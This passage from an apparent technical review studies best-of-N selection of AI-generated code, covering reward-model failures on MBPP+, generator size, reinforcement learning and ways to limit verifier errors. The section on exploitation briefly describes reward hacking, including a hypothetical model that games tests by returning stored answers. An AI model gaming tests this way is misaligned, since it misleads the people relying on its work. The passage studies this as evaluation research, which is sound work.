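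The distribution of the scores was a much less useful warning sign. On MBPP+, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha had the least reliable top scores of all thirteen, although its scores had looked roughly normal when Kwa and colleagues examined them, which had seemed mildly reassuring. A histogram of scores doesn't show which high-scoring programs are correct, and a measure of how spread out the top scores were predicted the failures worse than chance.

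Model size doesn't explain the results well either. The larger Starling and InternLM2 models, with 34 and 20 billion parameters, had no such problem on MBPP+, but Nemotron, the largest reward model in the study, did. The results changed slightly when the team used a different number of top answers than four. With the top two, all six negative results stayed negative, and one on GPQA also became negative. With the top eight, Eurus's result rose just above zero.

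### What the high-scoring wrong programs looked like

On MBPP+, Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs that reached the top four with the other wrong programs. The table gives the median difference across the six reward models.

| Feature | High-scoring wrong programs compared with other wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Length in characters | 13% longer |
| Number of lines | 3 more |
| Valid Python syntax | 1.8 points more common |
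| Defines the requested function | 2.1 points more common |
| Has a docstring | 2.9 points more common |
| Text outside the code block | 12.8 points more common |
| Contains examples or assertions | 13.3 points less common |

The typical high-scoring error was therefore a well-presented answer with wrong logic. Reward models trained on people's preferences between chat answers might well learn to favour explanations and tidy presentation, and these could raise a wrong program's score too.

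Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish this. It leaves out correct programs. If the high-scoring correct programs were just as polished, presentation would explain why both kinds scored well, but not why so many of the top-scoring programs were wrong. All six reward models also scored the same programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. A direct test would be to add an explanation to a program, or remove one, and measure how the score changes.

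Length alone probably doesn't explain the learned reward models' failure. When a rule preferred longer answers, its top-scoring answers were bad on all five tasks, whereas the reward models' were bad on only one.

An unfamiliar input format can also make accuracy decline as the number of candidates grows, at least in mathematics. Gui and colleagues used Tulu-3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to choose among up to 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. When it scored the answers in the usual way, accuracy didn't clearly decline. When they gave it only the answer, formatted as a message from the user, accuracy peaked with 4 candidates and was 6.0 points lower with 256. When they restored the normal chat format but replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy no longer clearly declined, so the missing question wasn't enough to cause the decline. They didn't run this check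 on MBPP+.

### One verifier, different generators

The MBPP+ results are averages over four generators, and they varied widely between generators. When Eurus scored Llama-3-8B's programs, the top four were correct 13.0 points more often than the average program, but when it scored Claude 3 Haiku's, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often. Between the best N and N = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 for Haiku. The other five reward models also helped with some generators and hurt with others.

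If the 507 MBPP+ pools were split evenly, each generator would have only about 127, so the individual figures are noisy. But a change from +13.0 to −12.7 is large enough that a different mix of generators could have produced a different list of failing verifiers.

Other studies disagree with this list in both directions. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Nemotron-340B was the best reward model on the MBPP-based benchmark, although it selected worse programs than random choice in PPE. ArmoRM, a general reward model, had no negative result in PPE, but *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it did worse than random choice on MBPP+ for three of four generators, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. It beat random choice for all four on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. A verifier can evidently select well from one set of programs and worse than random choice from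 another, even on the same benchmark.

MBPP seems to be unusually hard for selectors that only read the code. Mean log-probability and CodeRanker both sometimes did worse than random choice there. This may be because MBPP's descriptions are short, so the tests may depend on details that a verifier can't infer from the text. Reward models can still help, since AceCodeRM-7B recovered about a third of the headroom on MBPP+. But MBPP+ was the only programming task in PPE, so Gui and colleagues' results don't show whether the weakness is in judging code generally or only on this benchmark.

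### Larger pools and verifiers trained on code

PPE has other limits as evidence about current systems. Its generators date from 2024, the programs are short, most of the reward models were built for general preferences, and no pool has more than 32 candidates. The experiments in the next table, most of them from earlier sections, cover harder tasks, larger pools or verifiers built for code.

| Verifier | Task | Candidates | Selected accuracy as N grew |
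|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, general reward model | Competition problems | 8 to 64 | Fell in 8 of 10 cases |
| Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 agent runs | GitHub issues | Up to 32 | Fell for some |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Average of nine benchmark scores | 16 to 64 | Rose by 0.2 and 1.6 points for two generators |
| CodeT | MBPP+, HumanEval+, BigCodeBench | 50 and 500 | Level on two, 1.5 points lower on one |
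| SWE-RL's reproduction tests | GitHub issues | 160 to 500 | Rose by 1.0 point |
| Model-written tests | HumanEval+ | Up to 200 | Usually rose, fell in one setting |
| AlphaCode's filtering and clustering | Contest problems | 1,000 to 1 million | Rose by 13.2 points, with ten submissions allowed |

The Skywork result matters most for judging whether MBPP+ is a special case, because it used much stronger generators and much harder problems than PPE. The agent verifiers show that training on code doesn't prevent a decline when there is too little training data. AceCodeRM was trained on far more examples, and its results kept improving up to 64 candidates, though the gains had almost stopped for the stronger of the two generators.

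In their 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues drew 200 programs per HumanEval+ task, had another model write 100 tests, and chose the program that passed the most. Accuracy usually rose with the number of programs, but it fell with one combination of generator and test writer, a result they compare to Cobbe and colleagues' reversal. Wrong tests could cause such a fall, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program that makes the same mistake as the tests and so passes more of them than a correct program does. More tests helped at every pool size, including in the setting where accuracy fell as the pool grew.

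There is little evidence on how well reward models trained on large amounts of code select from more than 100 candidates. Lyu and colleagues' Top Pass beat random choice with 200 candidates, but a result at one pool size can't show whether accuracy peaked at a smaller one. *CodeScaler* reports selection from only eight candidates.

Some indirect evidence favours CodeScaler. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, designed a search that tests the highest-scoring candidates first and draws more if they fail. Their guarantee on how much sampling and testing the search needs assumes that programs with higher scores are at least as likely to pass the hidden tests. They checked this assumption for CodeScaler-8B on LiveCodeBench and report that it held both overall and for individual problems. If it held exactly, it would rule out a decline, but a check on a finite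 sample can miss a defect in the rarest scores. On some hard problems, the highest-scoring program failed, and the search had to test several top candidates before one passed.

These results support the four conditions for a decline to very different degrees. The first, that the selector picks the program with the highest score, is true of best-of-N selection by definition. The second is well supported, because every verifier examined closely gives some wrong programs very high scores. The third is that wrong programs are common enough among the highest-scoring ones to lower accuracy. This clearly held for a few general reward models on MBPP+ and probably for Skywork on competition problems. Among verifiers trained on code, the best evidence for it comes from those with little training data.

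The fourth condition is a large enough N, and two candidates were enough for the worst reward models. Published pools for the best code verifiers are too small to rule out a decline at larger N. My guess, based on similar cases, is that a plateau is more likely than a decline for those verifiers at a few hundred candidates.

### Three different things called exploitation

Researchers use "exploitation" or "reward hacking" for at least three processes. In best-of-N selection, a generator writes some wrong programs by accident, and the selector picks one that happens to score well. In reinforcement learning, training on the verifier's scores can make the generator more likely to write programs that score well. A model can also game tests deliberately, for example by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. Only the first process can happen without further training or a generator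 that already tends to game tests.

The MBPP+ failures are of the accidental kind, because the answers in PPE were fixed before the reward models scored them. The false positives in mathematics reported in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) are also accidental. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and judged 28 percent of them wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35 percent for those that needed three or four, and 49 percent for those that needed five to eight. Harder problems have fewer correct answers, so false positives make up a larger share of the accepted ones. The increase therefore doesn't mean that extra attempts made the results worse for any single problem.

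Training against a verifier can fail even when selection with the same verifier works. In the *CodeScaler* experiments, Skywork and AceCodeRM both beat random choice when selecting from eight programs. When Skywork was used as the reward for training a Qwen model on 44,000 problems, the model's answers became extremely long and training collapsed. With AceCodeRM, performance got steadily worse during training, although the reported result, 32.4 percent, was still above the untrained model's 25.0 percent. The Skywork collapse may have been due to instability rather than exploitation of the reward model, because the reward scores also fell. A generator that had learned to exploit the reward model should have kept its scores high.

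Training doesn't always lead a model to exploit a verifier's errors, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on 250 MBPP tasks with tests that accept certain wrong programs. The amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat throughout training, and the model still improved.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors instead. They sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of programs, and redrew the errors each time a task came up. If this happens with probability p, the average update, before some practical adjustments, is

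$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)A,$$

where A is the vector of training signals that the programs would have received from correct results. At p = 0.2, the average signal is 60 percent as strong but still points the right way. The trained model's average score was within a point of the error-free result at that rate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues note that their random errors don't represent a persistent blind spot, where the verifier rewards the same wrong program every time. Best-of-N selection is exposed to exactly that kind of error.

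Deliberate gaming is the hardest of the three to identify from a program alone. Suppose a version of `longest` returns stored answers for the three examples in its description and `None` for everything else. A selector that runs only those examples would accept it, whether the model meant to cheat or had started to write out the examples and stopped. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's reasoning or a comparison of its behavior with and without access to the tests. None of the selection experiments on MBPP+ includes such evidence, so their high-scoring wrong programs are best treated as ordinary mistakes.

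## How the gain depends on the generator

The same verifier can add 18 points to a weak generator's accuracy and only 3 to a stronger one's. The stronger generator may have less headroom, or the verifier may recover a smaller share of it. Headroom is the difference in accuracy between picking a sample at random and picking perfectly from the pool. Whether a user can replace one sample from a strong generator with many from a weak one depends on the strong generator's own accuracy as well as on selection.

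### Headroom at different levels of ability

If a generator solves a task with probability p, the headroom with N samples is

$$1-(1-p)^N-p.$$

With 32 samples, the headroom is 27 points at p = 1 percent, 87 points at 10 percent, 50 points at 50 percent and 10 points at 90 percent. A better generator therefore has less headroom on tasks that the weaker one often solved, but more on tasks that the weaker one almost never solved.

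Both effects appear in *The Larger the Better?*, where Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) drew 100 to 2,000 programs per task from four sizes of Code Llama, a family of open code models. The table shows headroom in points, calculated from their results.

| Benchmark (samples) | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (64) | 55.7 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 47.7 |
| MBPP (64) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 36.6 | 32.7 |
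| APPS, introductory (32) | 24.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| APPS, interview (32) | 7.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 21.1 |
| APPS, competition (32) | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

Larger models left less headroom on MBPP but more on all three parts of APPS, which are harder than MBPP. Headroom also depends on the number of samples. With 16 samples on HumanEval, the 7B and 70B models had almost the same headroom, 40.5 and 40.6 points.

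In the newer Qwen2.5-Coder family, size mostly affected how often a model succeeded on BigCodeBench, not which tasks it could solve. Galanti and colleagues found that the 32B model beat the 7B model by 8.7 points with a single sample, but the two differed by only 1.4 points on oracle pass@50. On LiveCodeBench, however, the 7B model's oracle pass@50 was 5.7 points lower than the 32B model's, so even a perfect selector couldn't have made up the whole difference.

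### Whether the verifier recovers a larger share

Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write unit tests. They used a 70B model to produce the training examples and kept only the tests that a known correct solution passed and wrong programs failed. For each of four generators, they drew 100 programs per task and chose the one that passed the most tests.

| Generator | HumanEval+: random / selected | MBPP+: random / selected |
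|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% / 72.0% | 49.2% / 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% / 78.0% | 70.5% / 76.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.7% / 78.7% | 69.3% / 72.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% / 86.4% | 71.6% / 75.2% |

The weakest generator, Llama3-8B, gained the most on both benchmarks. It had more failures to fix, but on HumanEval+ its gain was also larger relative to its original error rate (40 percent, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4o-mini). GPT-4o-mini's remaining failures may have been on tasks where no candidate was correct, or its wrong programs may have been harder to detect. We can't tell which without oracle scores for these pools.

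The pattern didn't hold on LiveCodeBench, where problems are harder. The strongest generator, GPT-4o-mini, had the largest gain there, at 4.4 points. The headroom formula would predict this if weaker models rarely solved those problems.

Accuracy doesn't fully determine the gain, either. GPT-3.5 gained 5.4 points on MBPP+ and Llama3-70B gained 3.1, though they started within about a point of each other. The two models differ in training as well as size. Training probably also explains much of the variation in Zeng and colleagues' AceCoder results, where one reward model recovered a much larger share of the headroom for Mistral-7B than for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is about the same size.

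Compressing a single model gives a cleaner comparison, because the architecture and the number of parameters stay the same. Galanti and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B with its normal 16-bit weights and with one-bit weights, which take up far less memory. The selector used visible tests to choose from 50 candidates. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Benchmark | pass@1: one-bit / 16-bit | Oracle pass@50: one-bit / 16-bit | Headroom recovered: one-bit / 16-bit |
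|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.5% / 89.3% | 98.2% / 98.2% | 66% / 52% |
| MBPP+ | 68.9% / 77.2% | 87.3% / 88.6% | 74% / 56% |
| BigCodeBench | 19.2% / 26.7% | 72.3% / 70.8% | 83% / 91% |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.6% / 16.8% | 35.4% / 34.3% | 98% / 100% |

The selector recovered a larger share of the weaker version's headroom on two benchmarks and a smaller share on the other two. The LiveCodeBench figures are unusually high, perhaps because many of this model's outputs there lacked the required code block. Visible tests easily reject such outputs, so selection mostly meant avoiding badly formatted answers.

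The gain also depends on task difficulty, even when the generator stays the same. Ma and colleagues divided HumanEval+ problems into five groups by how often a generator solved them, leaving out those with no correct candidate. Running more tests improved selection most on the harder problems, partly because a randomly chosen program is usually already correct on the easy ones.

These results don't support a general rule that verifiers recover a larger or smaller share for stronger generators. Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator gained less from the same reward model, but that finding concerns the total gain, which also depends on headroom.

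### Replacing one large-model sample with many small-model samples

A smaller model can write several programs in the time a larger one takes to write one. Hassid and colleagues found that generating one program with Code Llama 70B took about as much computation as generating 10 with the 7B model or 5 with the 13B model, and as much time as generating 14 with the 7B model.

The next table compares one sample from the 70B model with several samples from the smaller models. A task counts as solved if any sample passed the tests.

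| Benchmark | 70B, 1 sample | 7B | 13B, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.7% | 48.9% (4 samples) | 56.2% |
| MBPP | 57.3% | 57.3% (4 samples) | 62.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 22.6% | 23.0% (16 samples) | 23.1% |
| APPS, interview | 5.5% | 6.1% (16 samples) | 5.9% |
| APPS, competition | 1.7% | 1.6% (16 samples) | 2.1% |

Four 13B samples beat one 70B sample on every benchmark and took about 25 percent less computation. The 7B model saved computation only on HumanEval and MBPP. On APPS it needed about 16 samples, which took more computation than one 70B sample.

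These are oracle figures, because the same tests selected the program and judged it, so they apply to a user who already has a complete set of tests. Hassid and colleagues also tried selecting without tests, using each of the four Code Llama models to rank the 7B model's programs by mean log-probability. Larger rankers chose better programs, and the 7B model could beat its greedy program by ranking its samples. But for the same running time, one greedy program from a larger model always did better. Adding LEVER, a trained verifier that normally uses execution results, didn't help when those results were missing.

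Galanti and colleagues selected programs with visible tests and judged them with hidden ones, so that the same tests weren't used for both. Eight attempts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still matched or beat one sample from the 32B model.

| Benchmark | 7B, 8 attempts | 32B, 1 sample |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

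On an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, the eight attempts also finished 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast and used less energy and about a quarter of the memory. Eight attempts don't take eight times as long because the chip can write them in parallel. To produce the next token, it must read all of the model's weights from memory, but it can use each weight for every program in the batch. Suppose a model has P weights of b bytes each, and the chip reads β bytes and performs F operations per second. The time for one step with B programs is then roughly

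$$\tau(B)=\max\left(\frac{bP}{\beta},\;\frac{2BP}{F}\right).$$

The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. Until B reaches bF/(2β), extra programs add almost no time. With 16-bit weights, that point is about 295 programs on Nvidia's H100. Real systems have other delays, and generating eight MBPP+ programs with the 7B model took 1.73 times as long as generating one. A server that already handles many users has less spare capacity, so extra programs add more time there.

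The advantage also disappears when a small model needs many attempts. On two Apple computers, the 3B model needed 16 attempts to match one sample from the 14B model on LiveCodeBench, and those attempts took longer and used more energy than running the larger model.

Replacing a larger model with repeated samples from a smaller one is harder when model-written tests select the program, but the smaller model can still come close. With eight attempts and its own tests, a compressed version of the 7B model was 1.1 to 3.9 points behind a single 32B sample. Ma and colleagues found that, with CodeRM-8B's tests, 100 samples from Llama3-8B came within 3 points of one from Llama3-70B on the easier HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks, but reached only 15.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3 percent for the larger model.

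In all of these comparisons, the large model had just one attempt. When the 7B and 14B Qwen models each had eight attempts, the 14B model was more accurate on all four benchmarks, by 6.4 points on LiveCodeBench. For a user who can run the larger model several times, the reasons to choose the smaller one are speed and memory.

### When weak tests make the strong model unreachable

More samples can't always close the gap between a weak generator and a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues showed this by using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to select programs and the extended HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests to judge them. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from models including CodeGen, Code Llama, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o.

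They then estimated each generator's accuracy with an unlimited number of attempts. In that limit, the system eventually finds a program that passes the original tests, so its accuracy is the chance that such a program also passes the extended ones. A weak generator can't match one sample from a strong generator at any budget if

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the original tests}).$$

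For some of the weaker models, this inequality held with GPT-4o as the strong generator. More generally, the lower a model's single-sample accuracy, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For example, one HumanEval task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B's program converted each one to a whole number, which would turn 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

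Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write fragile programs that pass limited tests despite being wrong. That may be true, but the ceiling formula predicts much of the same pattern even if the tests accept the same share of wrong programs from every model, because a weaker generator writes more wrong programs. The weaker generator has a lower ceiling under either explanation.

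The relationship between model ability and false positives came mostly from tasks with poor tests. The tests were less than 90 percent precise on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, and the relationship was stronger on those tasks. Better tests would therefore help weak models most.

This result is compatible with the case for small models. On MBPP+, Galanti and colleagues' 7B model reached 78.6 percent with 50 attempts, just above the 32B model's 77.9 percent with one. On nearly every task, at least one of the 7B model's candidates already passed the original tests, so drawing more samples and selecting with those tests could add only a few points. The 7B model probably could not match a model that was right 85 percent of the time with one sample.

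Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, which limits how far their results apply. They removed tasks where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so the remaining tests effectively never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a model can both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones, and the team expects that such tests could widen the gap between weak and strong generators. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o. The models also differed in size, training data and family, so the results don't show which of these differences gave the less accurate models lower ceilings.

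### When wrong programs have a cost

A developer may lose more time to a subtle bug than a correct program would have saved. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a reward of 1, a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of C, and a task with no passing program a reward of 0. They shuffled each task's 200 samples 1,000 times and measured the average reward for different numbers of attempts, without deducting anything for computation.

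With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was better not to attempt the task at all. But the exact number varied a lot. At low penalties, the Code Llama and Command models benefited from many more attempts than Llama-3.1-70B did, and the team couldn't explain why.

The penalty causes this downturn, not falling accuracy. The paper illustrates this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with an 87 percent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Applying the ceiling formula to each group of tasks gives these results.

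| Maximum attempts | Correct program | Wrong program | No program | Reward with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.461 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.445 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.434 |

Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, but the reward peaks at two. By then, the system has returned a program for nearly every easy task. Later attempts mostly affect hard tasks, where only 37 percent of passing programs are correct.

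If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one carries a penalty of C, returning a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds C/(1 + C). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 80 percent for a penalty of 4. The advice to make fewer than ten attempts therefore depends on the penalty a user assigns to mistakes, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real application. The penalty would presumably be higher for security software than for a throwaway script.

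Incorrect programs that passed the original tests were also less readable than correct ones. They broke the requested naming and formatting rules more often for every model and measure the team examined.

### How reinforcement learning changes the pool

Reinforcement learning rewards a code model for programs that pass tests, which makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. This can raise single-sample accuracy while making other correct answers rarer. Suppose a model solves one task 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but average oracle pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent.

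In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this trade-off is widespread. Trained models did better with few samples, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. For code, the team compared a 7B Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems, and compared the 14B model DeepCoder with its starting model. They report that the starting models overtook the trained ones on programming benchmarks too.

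These comparisons vary training while keeping model size fixed, so they isolate the effect of training better than comparisons between model families do. The team treats pass@k as reliable for code because a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, but false positives in HumanEval and MBPP show that a wrong program can pass without being a blind guess. Some of the extra tasks counted as solved at large k may therefore be false positives, although the extended tests the team used for two of its three code benchmarks should reduce their number.

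In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined such crossovers, mostly in mathematics. Of nine public trained models, only one showed a statistically supported lead with few samples and deficit with many. It did so narrowly, and the result lost statistical support after correction for multiple comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one untrained model left 30.6 percent of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2 percent for its trained version, so the limit made the untrained model look worse.

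With a limit of 32,000 tokens and new competition problems, two 1.5B models showed a real crossover after between about 10 and 60 samples. Two 7B models showed no statistically supported loss, though this doesn't rule one out. In the 1.5B models, training improved results on most hard problems. The loss came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the original model could solve, where the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

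Other researchers attribute the crossovers to the choice of metric or to too little training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training software agents produced no narrowing in small pools of samples. It raised both pass@1 and pass@8 on 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified issues.

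| Stage of training | pass@1 | Oracle pass@8 | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 46.7% | 14.8 points |
| After supervised training | 35.2% | 51.1% | 15.9 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% | 17.7 points |

A version of the reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches also raised both measures, to 39.6 and 56.7 percent. Eight attempts are too few to test the claim about large k, because Yang's crossovers appeared at larger k. But eight is close to the number that many agent systems can run, and with eight attempts the trained model gave a selector a better starting point and slightly more room to improve.

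A drop in oracle pass@k at large k may also lead to a smaller drop in selected accuracy. If a generator solves a task 1 percent of the time, its oracle pass@256 is 92 percent, but selected accuracy with the verifier from the earlier ceiling example, whose error rates are both 10 percent, could never exceed about 8 percent. If training made the generator lose this task entirely, selected accuracy on it would therefore fall by at most about 8 points. If the same training raised another task's success rate from 20 to 50 percent, the ceiling for that task would rise from 69 to 90 percent. The trained generator could then have a lower oracle pass@256 and still produce better selected programs. Yue and colleagues and Yang measure oracle pass@k, so their results don't show how often this happens.

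## Ways to limit the damage from verifier errors

If a verifier gives some wrong programs very high scores, a developer can rely less on the top scores or gather better evidence about the programs that receive them. Relying less on the scores takes fewer resources, but it loses some of the gain on tasks where the top-scoring program is correct.

### Capping the number of candidates

A budget cap is an upper limit on N. It can prevent a decline, but it can't raise a plateau.

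For each of 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to choose a cap on N, the number of answers sampled per prompt, and measured accuracy with that cap on the other half. If the reward model's top four answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer on the first half, they picked the N that gave the highest accuracy there. Otherwise, they kept N at 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. This needed no extra samples, because a ranked pool of 32 is enough to calculate the expected accuracy at every smaller N.

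The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points (95 percent interval 0.19 to 1.68) compared with always using 32 candidates. Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations with bad top scores, all on MBPP+, where the average gain was 9.2 points. In four of those six, the best N was 1, so the ideal cap meant not using the verifier.

No test can show that a value of N is safe beyond the largest pool tested. Gui and colleagues prove that for any measured accuracy curve, another verifier could produce almost the same curve up to that pool size but lose the benefit of selection in larger pools. The two verifiers would differ only in scores too rare to show up in the test. Suppose a verifier's only defect is in its top 1 in 100,000 scores. A test with 500 tasks and 100 programs per task would contain, on average, 0.5 programs from that range. If accuracy is still rising at 100 candidates,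 that is a reason to test larger pools before using them.

### Soft selection

Soft selection gives every candidate some chance of being returned, with better chances for higher scores. If candidate i has score $s_i$, its chance is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}.$$

At λ = 0 this is random choice, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N selection. A rank-based version replaces each score with its position in the pool, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Here is an invented pool of three:

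| Candidate | Score | Chance by score, λ = 1 | Chance by rank, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 99.9% | 67% |
| B | 2 | 0.1% | 24% |
| C | 1 | 0.03% | 9% |

When a program's chance of being selected depends on its score, A's extreme score makes it almost certain to be selected. Using ranks instead of scores removes the effect of the large gap between A and B. If A is wrong and the other two are correct, rank-based selection returns a correct program 33 percent of the time, while best-of-N never does. If only A is correct, rank-based selection is right 67 percent of the time and best-of-N always is.

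Gui and colleagues compared rank-based soft selection with the caps on N, choosing λ on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other. Soft selection gained 0.68 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 on the six bad ones, and neither method was clearly better. Their similar results on the bad combinations are unsurprising, since λ = 0 and N = 1 both mean choosing at random. The cap takes less compute because soft selection needs all 32 samples.

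### HedgeTune

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for setting N or λ. It needs a set of answers that have both a verifier score and a true quality score. For code, a developer could get the true scores by running strong tests. HedgeTune converts the verifier's scores to quantiles and looks for the setting where a small increase no longer changes average quality. For best-of-N selection, that means solving

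$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where Q(u) is the chance that a program at score quantile u is correct. For the invented verifier whose top 2 percent of scores went mostly to wrong programs, the solution is N = 4.8, so HedgeTune would use five candidates.

For soft selection, the best λ is the one at which rank and quality are no longer correlated among the answers the selector returns.

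Average quality can have both a peak and a trough as N changes, so Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it has at most one or the other, whatever the true quality scores, is too general. Suppose 30 percent of programs are correct below the median verifier score, 80 percent between the median and the 90th percentile, 30 percent from there to the 99.9th, and 80 percent above that. The chance that the selected program is correct peaks at 60 percent with three candidates, falls to 33 percent with 50, and rises to 62 percent with 1,000. An algorithm that stops at the first peak would miss the later rise, so it is worth plotting the whole curve.

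The main experiments didn't test programs. In one, a small model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 general instructions, and a separate reward model supplied the "true" scores. Where quality rose and then fell as N grew, tuning N gave the peak quality, and tuning λ gave the same quality with a large pool. In another, the team reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5 percent of answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection then scored about 10 percent higher than best-of-N.

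### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-N selection can make a rare program up to N times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single sample from the generator. If the program is wrong and the verifier scores it too highly, the harm grows with N even when the verifier's average error is small.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit this multiple with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Each program y with score s(y) gets the weight

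$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{s(y)-c}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. It then goes through a second batch of samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If a pool of three samples has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.55 and the weights are 1.75, 1.25 and 0. If scores can't exceed 1, no program can become more than 2.25 times as likely as it was under the generator, however many samples the system draws.

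The guarantee assumes that scores have a known upper limit and that the verifier's average squared error on the generator's output, ε², is small. If the generator is correct with probability p, then with the right β, pessimistic selection falls short of an ideal selector that returns only correct programs by at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. The limit for best-of-N selection contains the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, which grows with N. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the pessimistic limit is about 0.22 times a constant for any large enough N, while the best-of-N term reaches 1 at 100 candidates, where it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, so best-of-N may do much better in practice. Accuracy under pessimistic selection can also fall as N grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level.

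The right β depends on ε and p, which a developer doesn't know in advance, so choosing it still takes labelled tasks. The second batch also takes more compute. On GSM8K's math problems, best-of-N accuracy with one reward model rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with pessimistic selection did not fall.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the degree of pessimism automatically. Their method uses the highest scores to estimate how quickly extreme scores become rare. It behaves more like best-of-N if they become rare quickly, and more cautiously if they don't. It improved on fixed strategies in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, none of which involved code. The estimate doesn't require labelled tasks, but on MBPP+ the distribution of scores predicted failure poorly.

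Gui and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because the public data included neither normalized scores nor the generator's probabilities, so neither method has been tested on the MBPP+ failures. The pessimistic algorithm as published seems to need only samples and bounded scores, so it should be possible to test it with rescaled scores.

### Averaging several verifiers

An ensemble scores each program with several verifiers and combines the results. If k verifiers have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average error is

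$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that the verifiers don't share. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five verifiers reduces the variance by 40 percent, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 50 percent.

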